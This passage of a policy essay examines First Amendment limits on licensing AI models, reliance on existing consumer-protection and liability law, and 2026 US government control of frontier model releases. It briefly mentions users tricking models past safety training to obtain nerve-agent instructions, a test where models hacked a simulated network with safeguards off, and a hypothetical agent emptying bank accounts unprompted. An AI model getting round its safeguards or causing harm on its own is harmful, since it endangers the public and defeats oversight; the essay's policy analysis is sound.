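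Courts have barely begun to consider whether AI output is speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her teenage son died by suicide following conversations with one of its characters. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. She declined in 2025, writing that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights. The case settled before any court decided the question. Barthold attacks her ruling at length, but it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge about harm that had already happened. When Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had never ruled on whether software or the output of a language model is speech.

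### Code that acts

A license might also regulate what a model does rather than the words it produces. The closest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a license to export it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of his encryption program, Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide proper review in court. The argument against AI licensing is nearly the same. But the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the ruling is not binding.

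The judges had also stressed that programmers read source code to exchange ideas, but they left open whether the same is true of object code, the version written for machines. Mark and Scher think that a model's trained parameters are more like object code, because nobody reads trillions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. They would therefore expect the First Amendment to protect a training algorithm but not the parameters it produces. Their argument is plausible, but nobody can read a DVD without a machine either, and a law requiring government permission to release DVDs would restrict films.

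Later courts mostly treated code as part speech and part conduct. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked DVDs. The Second Circuit, another appeals court, agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted its ability to unlock DVDs. A year earlier, the same court had upheld a rule requiring a seller of automated trading software to register with a federal commission. The seller had told customers to follow the program's buy and sell signals without using their own judgment.

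The trading case matters more as AI models become agents. When a model sends commands straight to a computer, there may be no reader whose rights Barthold could invoke. Licensing models that can break into networks unaided would be much more like regulating the trading software than restricting the propaganda in *Lamont*.

Barthold rejects this approach for chatbots, arguing that books are products too and that a chatbot exists to talk. But he accepts that the government may regulate an AI company's data practices, cybersecurity and energy use. He may have conceded more than he intended, because a license could require a developer to protect its model from theft without regulating what the model says. Much of the Blumenthal–Hawley license would consist of procedural requirements like this one.

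Opponents can reply that regulating the tools used to produce speech sometimes regulates speech itself. Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that large newspapers used, and the Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983. Refusing a license would be harsher than a tax because it would keep the model off the market. The government can avoid some of this difficulty by licensing only dangerous actions, but a model that explains how to make a weapon is still producing text for a person to read.

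### What the government would have to prove

Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that restrict speech because of its content, which means the government must have a compelling interest and the law must be narrowly tailored to it. If a law targets something else and burdens speech only indirectly, the government usually needs only an important interest and a law that reasonably fits it. Mark and Scher expect a license to involve both kinds of rule, because examiners often find out whether a model is dangerous by reading its output.

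An even stricter test comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have allowed this only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher think this test would apply if the government classified AI research as secret, but not if it required a license with proper safeguards. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information. So a grave enough danger can justify even an order against publication, though the order may achieve little once the information is out.

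To support licensing, Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). The Court upheld a ban on helping designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve conflicts peacefully, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. The government might therefore act on a future danger such as AI-assisted biological weapons. But *Holder* covered only help given to designated groups or coordinated with them. People could still publish the same ideas independently, as a developer does when it releases a model to everyone. The case is better evidence that the government's interest is compelling than that a license would be narrow enough.

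To keep the tests narrow, they advise modeling them on the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already have. A judge might well find such tests more precise than anything an agency invented, but borrowing them would invite regulatory capture. Easing the constitutional problem this way would therefore worsen the competition problem.

Salib expects safety rules to have difficulty meeting the requirement of narrow tailoring if courts treat AI answers as fully protected speech. Users are good at tricking models into ignoring their safety training. A regulator might want to block a model that explains how to make tear gas or rat poison, because users could probably trick it into explaining how to make VX, a nerve agent that is far deadlier. A court applying strict scrutiny might accept a rule against explaining VX but reject one that also covers the less dangerous chemicals.

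### A dangerous model and a biased one

Suppose an agency refuses a license because, in repeated tests, a model helped untrained people plan the production of a nerve agent, and its developer couldn't make it stop. The agency had to read the model's answers to learn this, so a court might well apply strict scrutiny. But preventing chemical attacks is about as compelling as a government interest can be. Outside experts can repeat the tests and compare the model's help with what people could find in a library. The developer can fix the problem and apply again without changing what the model says about anything else.

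The most doubtful part is the breadth of the remedy, because refusing a license blocks the model's poems and tax advice along with its chemistry. If a filter on the developer's own service would work, a court could reasonably ask why the agency didn't license the model with the filter. The agency would have a better answer for an open-weight model, since anyone who downloaded it could remove the filter.

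Suppose the agency refuses a license because it judges a model's answers about immigration to be biased. To do this it needs an official view of what an unbiased answer would be, and the developer could get its license only by bringing the model's answers closer to that view. The refusal therefore discriminates by viewpoint, which courts almost never allow. In *Moody* the Supreme Court held that correcting the balance of private expression is "no job for government". Better evidence of bias would not help the agency, because its purpose is improper.

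Writers who disagree about most of this debate are all wary of letting the government regulate AI models for bias. Szóka and colleagues call public health a legitimate government interest and contrast it with policing ideological balance, although they were discussing advertising claims, not weapons. Mark and Scher distinguish blocking bioweapon instructions from what they consider real censorship, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 changing the subject when asked to criticize the Communist Party. Salib, who would give regulators the most freedom, doubts that they could safely single out bigoted answers and suggests broader rules against threats of every kind.

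Altman's two examples of dangerous capabilities fall on different sides of this line. A license for models that can help create novel biological agents would resemble the nerve agent case. A license for models that are too persuasive would be much harder to defend, even if the agency ignored which opinions the models promoted, because changing people's minds is a large part of what free speech is for. Congress could probably still act against fraud or impersonation.

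An agency that disliked a model's politics would probably not admit it, and could call the model unsafe instead. Politicians have already shown an interest in AI bias: a 2025 executive order required the models that federal agencies use to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and the FTC's draft followed a year later. If the licensing law listed specific technical dangers and the tests for them, a court could check whether the model had failed those tests. If the law required only that a model be "safe" or "trustworthy", the agency would have much the same discretion as the mayor of Lakewood had.

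## Whether existing law can replace a license

TechFreedom's alternative to a license is to enforce the laws that already apply to AI, as Jung had argued in 2023. In the March 2025 comments that proposed the marginal-risk test for open models, TechFreedom said the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies should use the powers they have. Szóka signed two filings, in September and October 2025, that describe in much more detail what the FTC and the states should be able to do to an AI company.

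### How existing law works

The plan relies mostly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. In the October filing, Szóka and colleagues wrote that "standard consumer protection problems" do not require a new law of AI, just as they did not require a law of the horse.

The FTC's 2024 case against Evolv Technologies is a good example. Evolv sold security scanners that used AI, and the FTC charged it with falsely claiming that they would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless personal items. The FTC could bring the case under existing law because a false claim about a scanner is illegal whether or not the scanner uses AI. A licensing agency might have caught the problem before any customer relied on the product, but Congress could hardly require a license for every product whose maker might exaggerate.

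Cases about unfairness are harder. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 uses, including drafting customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC called that feature unfair because some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews in a short time and the feature had almost no honest use. Commissioners Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson dissented, and Holyoak warned that the theory would make developers liable whenever somebody misused a neutral product. Ferguson later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr as a burden on innovation (Jung 2026, *Trump's Two-Faced AI Policy*).

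The statute was the same in both years, so a developer can't tell from this case whether a similar product would be legal. Szóka and colleagues had already complained that companies settled all of the FTC's consumer protection cases about AI, which left the law "underdeveloped and untested" by judges. They wanted the agency to hold public workshops and then publish a policy statement with concrete examples. This would help, but they acknowledge that the statement wouldn't bind the FTC. Under a licensing system, whatever its faults, a developer knows before release whether it may go ahead.

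They would also relax some existing rules. They endorsed a bill by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that would let AI companies apply for waivers from federal regulations while testing new products, in return for regular reports on the risks.

### Limits on penalties and lawsuits

Every state has its own version of the FTC Act. All of these laws let private citizens sue, which the federal act does not, and most allow awards larger than the plaintiff's actual loss. In the September filing, Szóka and colleagues propose that Congress stop the states from applying these laws to AI services, at least to those that are nationwide or have many users. State attorneys general would enforce the federal law instead. They would have to give the FTC 30 days' notice before suing, and the FTC could take over the case.

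Private citizens could not sue under this plan, and states could not seek civil penalties for a novel practice. A court could order a company to stop the practice. The filing leaves open whether the court could also make the company repay its customers, though it says there is good reason to allow this.

The argument against penalties is that companies deserve fair notice. "Unfair" is so broad that a company may not know it is breaking the law until the FTC says so, and Congress has repeatedly refused to let the FTC fine companies in that position. This rule is reasonable for a business that misjudges a marketing practice, but it deters developers least from causing harms that nobody has seen before, and a new kind of AI model is likely to cause some of those.

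Suppose a company releases an AI agent that empties some customers' bank accounts in a way that no regulator foresaw. A state could get an order to stop it. If a second company then made the same mistake, the FTC Act would generally allow penalties only if the FTC had already written a specific rule, or had litigated the first case to a final order and could show that the second company knew of that order. Since the FTC settles nearly all its cases, the second company might well escape a penalty too.

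One sentence of the filing calls on Congress to preempt "the application of state laws to AI services", which read literally would include state laws on negligence and defective products. The surrounding pages discuss only consumer protection, so the authors may not have meant this. The difference matters because negligence suits would be the main remaining financial threat to a careless developer.

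### The Section 230 bill

TechFreedom had opposed an earlier attempt to make AI companies easier to sue. In June 2023 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed Section 230 protection from any claim or criminal charge where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision" of generative AI. On December 11 a coalition wrote to the Senate's leaders to oppose the bill and listed Ari Cohn, TechFreedom's free speech counsel, as the contact. According to TechFreedom, twelve other groups joined, ranging from the American Civil Liberties Union to Americans for Prosperity.

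Their main complaint was that the bill was too broad. They pointed out in the letter, which the R Street Institute (2023) published in full, that the bill's definition of generative AI would cover autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers. They gave the example of a musician who writes libelous lyrics and uses an online AI tool to produce the song. The company that supplied the tool could be sued for the lie, although it is entirely the musician's. A person who tricked ChatGPT into libeling someone might keep his own immunity for reposting the answer, while OpenAI lost its immunity for producing it.

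Cohn's second reason was that the bill would let states enforce their own laws against online speech. The letter cited a 2023 Texas bill that would have made websites liable for letting residents read how to get abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked such a law, but under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, Texas could have enforced it against any site that offered its users an AI tool.

Two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can stop. Cruz objected, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). His objection blocked the bill without a vote on its merits. Hawley said that the bill would only make AI companies "liable like any other company", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the musician example.

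Szóka's position is closer to Hawley's than this dispute suggests. The September 2025 filing says that Section 230 already doesn't protect generative AI tools from consumer protection law, because they create at least part of the content. A bill that removed immunity only for what an AI tool wrote would have avoided most of the coalition's objections, and on Szóka's reading it would have changed little.

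### Harms that a lawsuit cannot repair

If Congress rejected both licensing and broader liability, a developer would have less reason to be careful. TechFreedom's best answer is Cohn's argument that the law should punish the person who misuses a tool. He said that suing the toolmaker for other people's deliberate misuse encourages more of it, because lawyers will pursue the company with money and leave the culprit alone. The developer would still be liable for its own conduct, such as lying about its model's safety.

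This argument is persuasive for libel and most fraud, where the victim can usually name a culprit and the harm is limited. Existing law can also work quickly. Jung described in 2024 how the rapper Drake's record label used copyright law to get streaming services to remove a song with an AI imitation of his voice. A year after that removal, Drake withdrew one of his own songs when the estate of the rapper Tupac Shakur threatened to sue over another AI imitation. The first song was played millions of times before it came down, but nobody suffered lasting damage.

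The argument is much weaker for a catastrophe. Someone who uses a model to attack a power grid may be in another country, or may not care about going to prison. If an AI agent causes the damage without anyone telling it to, there may be no misuser to punish. Cohn also said that "no safeguards can possibly prevent" misuse by malicious actors. If he is right, the case for checking dangerous models before release is stronger, because safeguards after release will sometimes fail.

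Even unlimited liability would not deter a developer enough if the damage could exceed everything it owns. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The average damage is $1 billion a year, so society should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose only $50 billion, so the threat of lawsuits gives it reason to spend at most $50 million a year.

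The probability in this example is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The evidence about what models can do is better. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had, without human help, broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models extra initial access. A real company would be harder to attack. But a thief who stole such a model could also remove its safeguards, and could attack many companies at once.

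These results support testing before release more clearly than they support licensing. The institute did not need a licensing requirement to learn what the models could do. A license becomes necessary only if a developer sees alarming results and wants to release the model anyway, or refuses to let anyone test it.

### Federal control of releases in 2026

The Trump administration first tried to manage this risk without a license. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he had postponed a broader version in May because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The order he signed invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. According to Pillsbury, the director of the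 National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered.

The order said it did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It also directed the attorney general to prioritize enforcing existing criminal law against people who use AI to break into computers, as described in Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The order's text was close to what TechFreedom had been asking for.

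The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a TechFreedom ally, noted with relief in *Taxpayer Watchdog Responds to New AI Executive Order* (2026) that the order did not copy the FDA's system of approving drugs in advance. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout also welcomed the rejection of licensing but warned that a voluntary review based on classified tests could still turn into gatekeeping that favors incumbents.

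Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hoefer (2026) explained in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check its users' nationality. Anthropic said other companies' models could already do what worried the government. The models stayed offline until July 1.

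According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, the letter lifting the controls said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Only approved American organizations could use Mythos 5. A license might contain similar conditions.

OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 on June 26 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quoted the company saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default". Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, announced the limited launch as "bad news". His two positions may be consistent, since he had asked for an agency set up by Congress with known tests, and this process had neither. On July 8 the government gave OpenAI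 what the news site Axios called a green light for a full release.

The White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). In July an official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was choosing which organizations could use the newest models.

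The denial is true in the narrow sense that no statute requires approval. In practice, a company that had watched Anthropic lose its best products for almost three weeks would have had reason to fear refusing a request. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had already made the same charge in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Dean Ball, writing from the right, had reached the same conclusion in June in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

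The administration's framework for testing AI models was a poor version of licensing. It was finished in August but not published, CBS News reported the next month in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Large companies had seen it, but most open-source developers had not, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A developer can't prepare for a secret test, and a court would struggle to decide whether officials had applied it fairly.

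These events support the critics' fears about official discretion, but they also count against TechFreedom's alternative. The Commerce Department used existing law to withdraw Anthropic's models, and that law gave Anthropic less protection than a well-written licensing statute would have. According to an analysis in Lawfare, it is doubtful that using a model over the internet is an "export" at all. The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought the law didn't already cover it. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, Anthropic might also have qualified for an exception for widely available software.

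TechFreedom does not seem to have responded to the June events. In the October 2025 filing, Szóka and colleagues had made a similar point about the Federal Communications Commission. They argued that it can't regulate AI just because AI services use communications networks, any more than the Department of Transportation can regulate farming because trucks carry produce. They have not applied this reasoning to export controls.

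The closest thing to a response came in April, two months too early to be a direct reply. Jung attacked the Defense Department for labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge had blocked the label in March as probable retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and the government appealed. Jung called the administration's policy "torn between deregulation and despotism". His examples show that officials can punish a developer through purchasing rules as well as through a license.

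By late June some AI executives who had backed Trump's promise of deregulation were asking for formal rules, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). Large companies might hope to shape those rules, but they could also reasonably prefer a published test to an unexpected order from the Commerce Department.

### The bills of December 2026

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, though TechFreedom has long wanted Congress to do so.

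Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman requested in 2023, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It would give the government's power over releases the statutory basis it lacked in June. Whether it would also limit that power depends on its standards, deadlines and appeals.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the act, most developers would not have to wait for permission, but they might not know what could get a model blocked.

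The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. That liability would cover the case Cohn's argument leaves out, in which an AI agent does damage and there is no misuser to sue. It is also narrower than the liability in the Section 230 bill, because a company would be liable for what its own model did and not for a musician's lyrics. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

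All three would face opposition from free-market groups and probably from the president. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the incoming Congress had an appetite for "heavy-handed" regulation. He expected the threat of a veto to push them toward a lighter law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. The president may also see little reason to sign a licensing law when his administration has already held back two companies' models without one.
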